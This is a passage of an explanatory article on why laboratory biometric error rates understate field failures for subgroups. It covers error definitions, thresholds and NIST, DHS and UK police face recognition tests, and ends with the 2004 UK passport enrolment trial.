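# Why laboratory error rates understate field failures for subgroups of users

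## How biometric systems make errors and how they are tested

Biometric systems recognise people by a physical or behavioural trait such as the face, a fingerprint, the iris or the voice. Phone owners use them to unlock their devices, border agencies use them at passport gates, and banks and government offices use them to check that an online applicant is the person on the identity document. All these systems make mistakes, which testers summarise as error rates. A buyer usually sees a laboratory error rate long before anyone uses the system. Even when that rate is very low, the system may still turn away a large share of one group of its users.

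Most everyday uses of biometrics are for verification, in which a person claims an identity and the system compares a new sample with the single record stored under that identity. In identification, the system searches a whole database for a match to the person at the sensor. Verification is simpler and is enough to show where the errors arise.

The vocabulary comes from the ISO/IEC 19795 series of standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The core document, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021), defines the error rates and sets rules for measuring them. It is the second edition, and ISO/IEC has put a draft of the third to a vote. Before the series existed, Mansfield and Wayman (2002) had set out many of these rules for a British government working group in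 *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*.

### From enrolment to decision

A failure to enrol occurs when a biometric system cannot create a usable reference record for a person. When an employee enrols at an office's face recognition gate, for example, a camera photographs her, and software finds her face, extracts numerical features, checks the quality and stores the result as her reference record. She may then have to try the gate once or twice to confirm that the record works. The ISO/IEC definition includes people who cannot present the trait at all, people whose sample never reaches the required quality, and people whose new record does not reliably match them in the trial attempts. The failure rate depends on policy as well as technology, since a strict quality check with two tries will fail more people than a lax one with ten.

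The next morning she taps her card, in effect claiming to be the person on record, and looks at the camera. Again the software has to find a face, extract features and check the image's quality. It may also check that a live person, not a printed photograph, is in front of the lens. A failure to acquire occurs when the system cannot capture a usable sample from a person on a given occasion. Glare from a glass door might cause one. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (2025), report that earlier tests of complete face recognition systems consistently found failure to acquire to be the largest source of error.

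The matching algorithm then compares the features of the new sample with those in her record and produces a similarity score. If both samples are hers but the score is too low, the result is a false non-match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that the algorithm wrongly rejects. If a colleague taps her card and the algorithm accepts his face as hers, the result is a false match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between samples of two different people that the algorithm wrongly accepts. Both rates cover only completed comparisons, so ISO/IEC leaves out photographs that fail the quality check and never receive a score.

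In the last step, the system accepts or rejects the user. The false rejection rate ("false reject rate" in ISO/IEC's terms) is the share of genuine users whom the whole system turns away, whichever component failed. It includes failures to acquire, and ISO/IEC also gives a formula for a total that adds failures to enrol. Some studies call the false rejection rate the "false negative rate". For example, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) counts a rejection of a genuine person as a false negative whether the fault lay in the image capture, the identity document check, the liveness check or the face matcher.

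A system with a very low false non-match rate can still have any rate of failure at the camera. Anyone reading a test result therefore has reason to care which component failed, even if it makes no difference to the woman left outside the gate.

### The threshold

The threshold is the similarity score above which the system declares a match, and whoever runs the system can change it. Suppose a tester has twenty scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten come from pairs of photographs of the same person: 91, 88, 85, 83, 80, 76, 72, 66, 58 and 41. The other ten come from pairs of photographs of different people: 63, 55, 47, 38, 36, 31, 27, 23, 18 and 12. Four different thresholds give these results.

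| Threshold | False non-matches (of 10) | False matches (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 3 |
| 50 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 |
| 70 | 3 | 0 |

No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because the most similar pair of strangers (63) scores higher than the two least similar same-person pairs (58 and 41). Real systems have far lower error rates, but adjusting the threshold to reduce one kind of error still increases the other. An operator who is more concerned about impostors sets a high threshold and accepts that more legitimate users will be locked out. A false non-match rate therefore means very little on its own. In the first row it is zero, but the system accepts three in ten strangers. ISO/IEC therefore requires testers to report the false non-match rate together with the false match rate at the same threshold.

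In the example, the person whose two photographs score 41 fails at three of the four settings, while the person who scores 91 passes at all of them. If the low scorers share a trait, such as skin that photographs poorly in the gate's lighting, an operator who raises the threshold for security will mainly lock out that group.

The quality check is also adjustable. A stricter check keeps more poor images from reaching the algorithm, which reduces false matches and false non-matches but increases failures to acquire. A supplier can therefore improve the matching figures without the system accepting any more genuine users.

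### Attempts and transactions

Most biometric gates let people try more than once. An attempt is one presentation of a face, finger or voice, and a transaction is all the attempts a person makes before the final decision. If the policy allows three attempts, a transaction ends at the first success or after three failures.

Counting failures by transaction and by attempt gives different rates for the same events. Suppose 100 employees each try to enter through a gate, and 90 get in on the first attempt. The other 10 try again, and 6 get in. The remaining 4 make a third attempt, and 1 gets in, leaving 3 outside. The failure rate is 3% for transactions, 10% for first attempts, and about 15% for all attempts (17 failures in 114). All three rates are correct, but comparing one product's 3% transaction rate with another's 15% attempt rate does not show which product is better.

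The failure rate for a whole transaction cannot be reliably calculated from the rate for a single attempt, because one person's attempts are not independent. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The employees in the example failed all three thirty times as often. Of those who had failed once, 40% failed again, often because whatever spoiled the first photograph was still there for the second. ISO/IEC warns that estimates built up from single comparisons can be quite inaccurate for this reason, and requires testers to measure transaction rates directly, with as many attempts as the policy allows.

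Mansfield and Wayman also distinguish matching error rates, which are proportions of comparisons, from false rejection rates, which are proportions of transactions and include failures to acquire. If a system allows three attempts per transaction, a user whose attempts all end in failed captures or false non-matches, in any combination, counts as one false rejection. Extra attempts also help impostors, because a false match on any one of the three lets them in.

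### Technology, scenario and operational evaluations

The standards recognise three kinds of test, a division that Mansfield and Wayman credit to Phillips and colleagues.

A technology evaluation tests algorithms on stored samples. The tester collects images that the developers have not seen and runs every algorithm on the same files. One of the largest such evaluations is the face recognition benchmark of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which uses border, visa application and arrest photographs. Because the files do not change, the results are repeatable, and differences in results come from the algorithms. The collection can also be much larger than a tester could gather from live participants, which helps in measuring rare errors.

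The method leaves out nearly everything that happens before a photograph is stored. People whom the camera could not capture are missing from the collection. Testers can count the images too poor for the algorithm to extract features from, but they can't ask the person to take off a hat or step closer. Mansfield and Wayman advise testers to choose data that is "neither too difficult nor too easy" for the algorithms. This is sensible for ranking them, but the results don't predict how a system will perform at a particular building entrance in winter.

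A scenario evaluation tests a complete system on recruited volunteers in a simulation of its intended use. The tester sets up the camera, lighting, signs and instructions to resemble the intended site. Because the tester knows who everyone is and records what they do, the test can measure every rate defined above and can often trace a failure to its cause. It is expensive, and its results apply only to the extent that the simulation matches real use. ISO/IEC notes that people with disabilities could be under-represented among the volunteers, and Mansfield and Wayman add that people with the strongest objections to the technology are unlikely to volunteer. In 2002 they thought the field understood demographic effects so poorly that the difficulty of finding a test crew similar to the target population would always limit what a test could predict. Volunteers may also be better instructed or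 more bored than the public.

An operational evaluation tests a system in real use with its real users. The tester controls very little. The light changes through the day, staff differ in how they help people, and nobody is certain who was at the gate. When a gate rejects someone, the tester can rarely tell from the log whether the system turned away a genuine user or correctly stopped an impostor. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 6* (2012) therefore uses a cruder measure for field data, the system rejection rate, which is the share of all transactions that end without recognition. This rate counts false rejections together with rejected impostors and genuine users who used the system incorrectly.

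According to ISO/IEC, operational tests include rejections of genuine users who presented their face or finger badly or did not follow the instructions. Testers in the other two kinds of evaluation often exclude these rejections. Excluding them makes sense when the aim is to compare products, but the test then leaves out rejections of users who cannot hold still or cannot read the instructions.

Field records have a further drawback for anyone interested in groups. According to Cook and colleagues, privacy law and other protections leave operators with little demographic information about the people in their data, so an operator may see that rejections are frequent and be unable to find out who is being rejected. (A newer part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (2024), sets requirements for reporting differences between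 demographic groups in all three kinds of test.)

### Why a low rate and a high rate can both be right

A technology evaluation can report a low error rate while a system in the field rejects some users at a high rate, and both rates can be correct. The evaluation usually reports a false non-match rate, which is calculated over comparisons of successfully captured images and averaged over everyone in the collection. The field rate measures how many people a whole system turns away in a particular place.

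Averaging alone can hide a high error rate in a small group. If a group makes up 5% of users and the system wrongly rejects 20% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else, the overall rate is just under 1.5%, which most buyers would be pleased with.

Capture conditions can have a larger effect, as Cook and colleagues showed unusually clearly in a scenario evaluation of two face-capture kiosks. Both kiosks were already in limited use, and 624 volunteers took part. One kiosk failed to acquire images of more than twenty times as many people as the other. In a statistical model that held other factors constant, failures to detect a face rose from 0.28% for the volunteers with the lightest skin to 24.34% for those with the darkest. The researchers traced the problem to old, freely available face-detection software. They then tested similar software on the same volunteers' enrolment photographs, taken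 facing the camera against a grey background with glasses and hats off. The problem did not appear, so a technology evaluation using those photographs would have missed it.

Fatima and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. Working with the US General Services Administration, they had 3,991 people use their own phones to photograph their identity documents and themselves, once for each of five commercial products. The average false negative rate was between 10.5% and 15.8% for four of the products and 53.1% for the fifth. Three of the five used face-matching algorithms that had been through NIST's programme. The result shows that a product's rejection rate cannot be inferred from its algorithm's benchmark score. It does not show that the algorithms did badly, because the document check or the liveness check could also have caused a rejection.

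Laboratory tests can also overstate field failures. The participants in that study never learned whether a product had accepted them, so they had no chance to correct a blurred picture, as a real applicant often would. Testers may choose stored images that are more difficult than those at the intended site, or recruit a higher proportion of known difficult cases than exists in the public. ISO/IEC notes that a first attempt may be more likely to fail than later ones, so a test of newcomers can overstate the failures of employees who pass the same gate every morning. ISO/IEC also notes that field performance may improve as users get used to the system, or worsen as ageing makes their faces and fingers differ from the records made at enrolment.

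## Reading a published error rate

Suppliers usually quote an error rate as a single number, such as a false non-match rate of 0.3%. Before applying it to a group of users, a reader needs to know which images the tester used, where the tester set the threshold, whose faces the software compared, what happened to images it could not process, and which people count most in the average. Some of these choices can change the rate tenfold without any change to the algorithm.

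NIST's face recognition benchmark is a good one to practise on because the institute publishes its methods in detail. Developers often submit prototype algorithms rather than finished products. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) used the benchmark to study demographic differences, running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

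### The photographs

The images came from four collections: US police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and photographs from border crossings. The first three mostly complied with the standards for portrait photography. The border photographs did not, because the crossings allowed little time or control over the surroundings. The groups with the most false non-matches differed between collections.

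| Photographs | Quality | Who had more false non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | High | Asian and American Indian people (Black people had the fewest) |
| Immigration applications | High | Rates so low that differences were difficult to measure |
| Border crossings | Lower | People born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people |

A border agency that had seen only the mugshot results would have expected Black travellers to have the least trouble at its gates. Grother and colleagues attribute the reversal to image quality, since police forces had standardised their photographic setup to produce good images across races. That is plausible, but the study did not test it. The mugshots were labelled by race and the border photographs only by country of birth, so the groups are not the same, and people under arrest in the United States differ from foreign travellers in other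 ways. The researchers also note that ageing may explain part of the mugshot result, if more years had passed between the two photographs of people in some groups than in others.

False non-match rates ranged from below 0.5% for some algorithms to above 10% for others, while rates for different groups usually differed by less than a factor of three. A threefold difference affects more people when the starting rate is higher. Going from 0.1% to 0.3% means two more rejections per thousand people, while going from 5% to 15% means a hundred more. A more accurate algorithm therefore reduces the difference in percentage points between groups even if the ratio stays the same.

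NIST now publishes results by group in an online table, *FRTE Demographics*. For false non-matches, NIST compares medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks with good reference portraits, and lists each algorithm's best and worst rates among regions of birth. This part of the table has no columns for age, so an operator cannot use it to check the rate for elderly Caribbean travellers, who stood out in 2019. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported after NIST's September 2026 update that different algorithms had taken the lead but the disparities remained.

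### Why the two errors have different causes

False non-matches depend strongly on how the photo is taken. NIST gives two examples of how a camera can create a difference between groups. Bad exposure can leave dark skin too dark or fair skin too bright, and a camera not adjusted for very tall or very short people photographs their faces at an angle. The affected group depends on the installation, and the kiosk study by Cook and colleagues is an extreme case. Practical remedies include better lighting and a second attempt.

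False match rates differ between groups even when every photograph is excellent. Some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another, and NIST suggests that too few training images of a group can cause this. In the 2019 study, false match rates were highest for people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe, and they differed by up to a hundredfold between countries. Rates were two to five times higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged. Several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces, which fits the training explanation, although NIST did not retrain any algorithm to check it.

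Differences in false matches between groups also matter to readers mainly concerned with how often genuine users are rejected. According to Grother and colleagues, the vast majority of systems apply one fixed threshold to everyone. If an operator raises it because false matches are too common in one group, the system rejects more genuine users in every group.

The same researchers criticise academic studies that compare groups at equal false match rates instead of at equal thresholds. Suppose a gate rejects 1% of group A and 2% of group B at its threshold of 60, and B's false match rate is ten times A's. To equalise the false match rates, a researcher must raise the threshold for B, perhaps to 70, and may then report that the system rejects 5% of B. But the gate still uses 60, so it still rejects 2% of B. The reported results also omit the tenfold difference in false match rates that exists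 at the gate's threshold.

### Who the impostors are

Testers who measure false matches by pairing people at random get many easy comparisons, such as a young man with an elderly woman. A real impostor is more likely to use the document of someone who looks like him.

Suppose a population consists of ten equally large groups, and an algorithm never confuses people from different groups but falsely matches 1 in 1,000 pairs within a group. Only a tenth of random pairs come from the same group, so a tester who pairs people at random will report a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. An impostor who picks a victim from his own group will succeed 1 time in 1,000, which is ten times the reported rate.

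In the Remote Identity Validation Rally, the US Department of Homeland Security tested 16 companies' products for comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* lists 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, demographically similar impostors raised the median system's false match rate 11-fold. Ten of the 16 products met all the department's minimum requirements, but only seven had acceptable false match rates against similar impostors. At least three products therefore passed overall but had unacceptable false match rates on the more realistic test.

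An earlier round of the department's testing produced a similar figure. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that the testers asked for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Against random impostors, four of 14 systems had at least three times the expected rate, so the nominal setting was unreliable even in that test. Against impostors of the same sex and race and a similar age, ten systems were more permissive than expected and two were in the expected range. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the test facility, gave a factor of about ten as a rule of thumb.

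An operator who wants to accept no more than 1 in 10,000 similar impostors must therefore choose a threshold that accepts only about 1 in 100,000 random impostors. That stricter threshold rejects more genuine users, and the false non-match rate in the supplier's brochure may have been measured at a looser one.

NIST advises testers to pair people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, and the false match half of its online table follows this advice. NIST sets the threshold in that half to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, but in the false non-match half it sets the threshold to give a rate of 1 in 100,000. The two halves also use different images. A reader who takes one figure from each half to describe a single system is therefore combining results from two different tests.

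### The threshold in use

Researchers sometimes report a summary across all thresholds instead of results at one. One common summary, the area under the ROC curve, averages the share of genuine pairs that a system accepts over every false match rate from 0 to 100%. Nearly all of that range is irrelevant to a bank or a border gate, because 99.9% of it lies above 1 false match in 1,000. Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, tested two freely available face recognition systems on the same photographs. FaceNet had the larger area, but ArcFace accepted more genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, so a buyer who relied on the area would have chosen the worse system for almost any practical purpose.

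A UK police system shows what happens when an operator changes the threshold. Forces search for the faces of unknown suspects among about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns a list of candidates, which a trained operator and an investigating officer are supposed to check. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

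The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test the software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The testers placed reference pictures of the volunteers among about 180,000 real custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnicity. They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the correct record came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

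When a search is for someone who is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold. The table gives this rate for photographs of each group. Its last row gives the share of true matches that the software found.

| Group searched for | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
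| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| *True matches found (everyone)* | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

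At a threshold of 0.80, the error rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for White women. That ratio is very uncertain because it depends on a handful of errors among the White women. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 57. Looking only at ratios would therefore make the lower threshold seem fairer. Combining the sexes also hides the difference between women and men, since the 5.5% rate for Black people at 0.80 is an average of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

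At 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the software missed more true matches: 13% for Black people, 9% for White people and 2% for Asian people. For Black men the figure was 17%. A miss doesn't harm a suspect, but the same error at an office gate would keep a genuine employee out. The groups also ranked differently in NIST's mugshot results, where Black people had the fewest such errors and Asian people had more, so a pattern across many algorithms is a poor guide to how one product will perform.

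The Home Office has not published the threshold that police use, but it says that at the operational setting the software finds the true match in over 99% of searches for people who are in the database. In NPL's results, that implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, or no threshold at all. At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was already 9.9%, so the Home Office understated the problem when it wrote that the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

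*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes how the setting came about. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and their national council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

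NPL's figures cannot show how many of the lost leads were correct. On the test photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would have reduced the share of true matches found by only 8 percentage points, which suggests that many of the lost leads were wrong. But the volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, while police searches often start from CCTV or doorbell footage. Poor images tend to lower the scores of true matches, so a strict threshold may lose many more of them in practice. NPL warns that operators may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

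The Home Office responded to the test results by saying that trained staff check every candidate and always have. It bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate for a review, while police forces reissued their guidance. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, the data protection regulator, the deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO about the bias earlier. Cognitec told the trade press that newer versions of the software were more accurate and much less biased, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

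The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and not evidence, and some users had uploaded blurred photographs. The human check is therefore weaker than the Home Office's reply implied, although police documents from November 2025 recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches. About a week before the inspectors' report, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans for a new law and an independent oversight body.

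Idemia's replacement algorithm did far better on the same photographs. In NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), no true match scored below 3981 and no stranger scored above 3051. With any threshold between those scores, the algorithm made no errors for any group. Outside that range, error rates differed between groups. At a threshold of 7727, for example, the algorithm missed 10% of true matches for Black women and 5% for Black men.

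The error-free range may be narrower in police work, or may not exist. Blurred images could lower the scores of some true matches below 3981, and a larger database gives strangers more chances to score above 3051. In a simple model, each comparison with a stranger has an independent probability *p* of a false match, and a search of *N* records returns at least one wrong candidate with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 1 in 10 million, this probability is 1.8% for NPL's 180,000 records and 85% for the police's 19 million. The model may not apply to Idemia's algorithm, because some search algorithms do not work by one-to-one comparisons. Only a test at full scale would show how much of the error-free range remains, if any.

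### Failed images and mixed averages

A tester also has to decide how to count an image from which the software cannot extract any features. NPL counted these cases as completed searches that returned no candidate. With Cognitec's software, this happened only once in the 3,513 searches for people in the database, so it made no difference to the result. With more failures, the convention would distort the two rates in opposite directions, because an unreadable image counts as an error if the person is in the database and as a correct result if the person is not. A product that could not read dark faces in poor light would therefore seem to have a low false positive rate for Black people.

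NPL's testers also helped the software. When an image was out of focus or the volunteer's eyes were closed, the photographer took another. For 28 images with odd results, the testers used a product feature to mark the eyes by hand and run the search again. Police can do the same, but an unattended gate has no operator to do it.

Grother and colleagues do not report failures to enrol, because they worked from stored photographs and had no record of how people interacted with the cameras. They recommend that anyone reporting a difference between groups say whether it arose at the camera, in the quality check, in face detection or in the comparison. In the Rally, for example, the products had little difficulty taking the selfie, but some could not cut the face out of the photographed identity document, and a couple of those failed more often for some groups than for others.

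The last thing to check is which groups dominate the average. NPL calculated how often Cognitec's software would return a wrong candidate at a threshold of 0.70 for three mixes of people. The rate was 34% with equal numbers from each of the six groups in the table, 15% with the ethnic mix of the national census, and 13% with the mix of people whom police arrest. The software, threshold and error rate for each group were the same in all three calculations. White men make up about 69% of the arrests in NPL's data and Black women about 1%, so the 71.6% rate for Black women hardly affects the average. Yet Black women account for 9% of the wrong people at the top of the candidate lists.

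An error rate averaged across algorithms is also of little use to an operator, who normally uses one algorithm and needs the figures for that one. Grother and colleagues decline to calculate such averages, comparing this to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami.

### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful for comparing algorithms on equal terms. In a slide presentation, Grother describes NIST's benchmarks as independent, free, regular, repeatable and fair. A supplier's own test is seldom all of these.

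Benchmarks also show how algorithms have improved. Grother's slides include two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2014 scored the pair so low that nearly half of all pairs of strangers would score at least as high. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave it scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. The improvement is large, though this is a single, hand-picked pair.

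Better algorithms have also reduced the absolute differences between groups. Many algorithms correctly accept 98–99% of genuine pairs in every group, and the absolute gaps are often below one percentage point. However, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that false match rates can still be more than 100 times higher for one group than for another. Even in 2019, Grother and colleagues found several search algorithms with no detectable demographic differences in false positives. Buyers have good reason to start with the algorithms that do well on such tests.

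A gap of one point can still matter at a busy site. If a gate correctly accepts 99% of one group and 98% of another, it wrongly rejects 100 of every 10,000 travellers in the first group and 200 in the second. Those figures also assume photographs like NIST's. The complaint that NIST tests only ideal portraits is partly wrong, because the 2019 study included border photographs, but the study used no images from video surveillance or the internet. Grother and colleagues advise system owners to measure their algorithms on the images their systems produce, with a testing laboratory's help if necessary.

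## Counting the people who cannot be enrolled or captured

Even when operators test an algorithm on their own images, the false non-match rate misses some people because it covers only completed comparisons. A bricklayer whose fingerprints are too worn to enrol never gets a reference record. A woman who enrolled when her hand was steadier, but now shakes too much for the scanner, has a record but no new sample to compare with it. Neither failure changes the published rate.

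### Putting them back

To count these people, a tester has to start with everyone who needs the system and follow them through each stage. For a single attempt, the share who end up rejected is:

total rejection = 1 − (1 − failure to enrol) × (1 − failure to acquire) × (1 − false non-match rate)

Each bracket is the share of people who get through one stage, and the product of the brackets is the share who get through all three. The system rejects everyone else. Suppose the three failure rates are 1%, 2% and 1% in the general population, and 5%, 10% and 2% in a subgroup. Applying these invented rates to 1,000 people from each group shows what happens to them.

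| | General population | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot enrol | 10 | 50 |
| Enrol, but the system captures no usable sample | 20 | 95 |
| Give a usable sample, but the algorithm rejects it | 10 | 17 |
| Get through | 960 | 838 |

Total rejection is 16.2% in the subgroup, about four times the 3.95% in the general population, while the published false non-match rates differ only by a factor of two. False non-matches make up about a quarter of all rejections in the general population but only about a tenth in the subgroup, so the false non-match rate, which suppliers usually quote, is least informative for the people who are rejected most often.

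The formula is exact as long as each rate is a share of the people who reached that stage, even if failures at different stages are related. In practice, a reader often has to take the three rates from three different tests, with different people and equipment, so the result is only an estimate.

Mixing tests is risky because the stages affect one another. A stricter quality check at enrolment, for example, might cut the subgroup's false non-match rate from 2% to 1% but raise its failure to enrol from 5% to 8%. The published error rate would halve even though total rejection would rise from 16.2% to 18%.

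### The passport trial of 2004

In the early 2000s the British government planned a national identity card that would carry a record of the holder's face, irises and fingerprints. Mansfield and Rejman-Greene examined the idea for the government in *Biometric Feasibility Study* (2003) and called for pilots to get good estimates of performance. The UK Passport Service, together with the Home Office and the driver licensing agency, then commissioned the IT company Atos Origin to run an enrolment trial.

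The trial opened in April 2004, two months late. Information Age's *Technical problems hold up identity cards trial* (2004) quotes a document that attributed the delay to "hardware, software and ergonomic problems leading to inconsistent enrolment". According to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, the trial ran at four fixed sites, with a mobile unit added in the summer.

*The Identity Project* (2005), a critical assessment of the card scheme from the London School of Economics, gives the fullest account of the results. In all, 10,016 people took part. The detailed results cover a quota sample of 2,000 people, chosen to match the general population, and a separate sample of 750 disabled people, 250 short of its target. Staff recorded each person's face, irises and fingerprints, then recorded them again a few minutes later to compare the two sets.

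| | Enrolled | Verified, of those enrolled | Through both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, quota sample | 100% | 69% | 69% |
| Face, disabled sample | 98% | 48% | 47% |
| Iris, quota sample | 90% | 96% | 86% |
| Iris, disabled sample | 61% | 91% | 56% |
| Fingerprint, quota sample | 99% | 81% | 80% |
| Fingerprint, disabled sample | 96% | 80% | 77% |

The last column is the product of the other two, assuming that everyone who enrolled went on to attempt verification. The trial's verification failures include both failed captures and false non-matches, so the formula has two bracketed terms here instead of three.

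The iris results show the same pattern as the invented example above, but in real data. Among people who had enrolled, verification failed for 4% of the quota sample and 9% of the disabled sample, a ratio of about two. When enrolment failures are included, the rates were 14% and 44%, a ratio of more than three. Someone choosing a technology for disabled users on verification rates alone would pick the iris scanner, at 91%, but the fingerprint scanner got far more of them through both stages. With face recognition, by contrast, almost everyone enrolled and the failures came mainly at verification.

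Failure rates also varied with age and ethnicity. *UK Identity Cards and Social Exclusion* (2005), an analysis of the trial by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that iris enrolment failed for 22% of older participants, 19% of Black participants and 14% of East Asian participants. According to LSE, older people who did enrol then failed verification at a rate of 5.37%, compared with 1.19% for people aged 18 to 24. That comparison excludes the older people whose irises the system could not record.

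For fingerprints, 2% of Black participants could not enrol at all, and 45% needed more than one attempt, compared with 30% of participants overall. Statewatch's *UK* (2005) reports much lower success rates, from 54.7% for Black participants to about 71% for White and Asian participants, and describes them as the share who gave a usable record. These are almost certainly first-attempt rates, since they closely fit the figures for repeated attempts. Reading them as final enrolment rates would suggest that nearly half of the Black participants could not enrol, instead of 2%.

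The largest difference within a single group was between two sites. Face verification failed for 78% of Black participants at one site and 26% at the other. The trial report attributed many of the face failures to lighting, which is also the most likely explanation for this difference, although the participants at the two sites may have differed in other ways.

Everyone in the quota sample enrolled on at least one of the three biometrics, but 0.62% of the disabled sample could not enrol on any. Privacy International applied that rate to the UK's 10 million disabled people and estimated that 62,000 would be unable to enrol. LSE's figure of 862,000 must be a mistake, because it would require a disabled population of about 139 million. Even the smaller estimate is uncertain, because it is based on about five people in a disabled sample of 750. Two failures would have given a national figure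 of about 27,000, and nine would have given 120,000.

Still, five is many more than one would expect if the three kinds of failure were unrelated. Enrolment failed for about 2% of disabled participants on face, 39% on iris and 4% on fingerprint. Multiplying those rates gives 0.03%, or about one person in 3,200. The actual rate was about twenty times higher, so people who failed on one biometric tended to fail on the others. A second or third biometric therefore helps fewer people than the separate rates suggest.

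### "Not a test of the technology"

When the results came out in May 2005, Home Office minister Tony McNulty told reporters that the trial had studied people's experience of enrolling and had not tested the technology. According to Finextra's *ID card trial exposes biometric failings*, he also said the high failure rates were part of the reason the cards would carry all three biometrics.

His description predated the results. In June 2004, while the trial was still running, a minister told MPs that it would test "the processes around, and user experience of" enrolment. But three months earlier, the MP Claire Curtis-Thomas had asked whether some categories of people had higher failure rates. According to Hansard, the minister Beverley Hughes replied that a specific objective of the trial was to test enrolment on people who might find it difficult, and that the data would shape the procedures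 for those who could not give a biometric. The government had therefore presented the trial as its way to find out which people the system would fail.

The Home Office also used the results when they were convenient. In the House of Commons' *Identity Card Technologies*, the Science and Technology Committee noted that another minister had quoted the trial's statistics in June 2005 to answer a question about failures to acquire. The committee called the Home Office inconsistent and asked whether it accepted the figures. The Home Office's reply, *Identity Card Technologies* (2006), rejected them as a valid measure of performance because the equipment had not been configured for a national scheme, but accepted that they showed the "base level" to expect from off-the-shelf equipment. It also questioned LSE's impartiality, because senior members of the LSE team held prominent positions in organisations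 opposed to identity cards. That is a fair warning about LSE's conclusions, though the news coverage gives the same success rates for face and fingerprint as LSE does.

The Home Office had a point about verification, because a success rate of 69% or 96% means little without the false match rate at the same threshold. Potter (2005) notes in *Biometric trial results* that the organisers did not try to compare the accuracy of the three technologies. Results from 2004 also cannot predict how a well-configured system would perform today.

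The objection is much weaker for enrolment. The 39% are people who came, tried and left without an iris record, on equipment that enrolled 90% of the quota sample. The samples had 750 and 2,000 people, so chance cannot account for a gap that large. Better cameras would probably have narrowed it, but the trial cannot show by how much. Finding out how many people a system will fail to enrol requires a study of the whole enrolment process, which is what the government said it had commissioned.

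A laboratory test would have given little warning. NPL tested several biometric products on about 200 users in 2001, and LSE gives the failure-to-enrol rate for iris recognition in that test as 0.5%, or one person. The rate in the quota sample was twenty times as high. Some of the increase may be due to different equipment rather than the people or the setting. But LSE says that most biometric trials up to then had used volunteers who were predominantly white male professionals between 20 and 55.

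The trial was easier than real use in one respect. Participants gave their second sample minutes after the first, so the results don't reflect ageing, illness or a new haircut. Even so, Privacy International describes a woman whom the face system failed to recognise because she had tucked her hair behind her ears between samples.

### Lasting causes of failed capture

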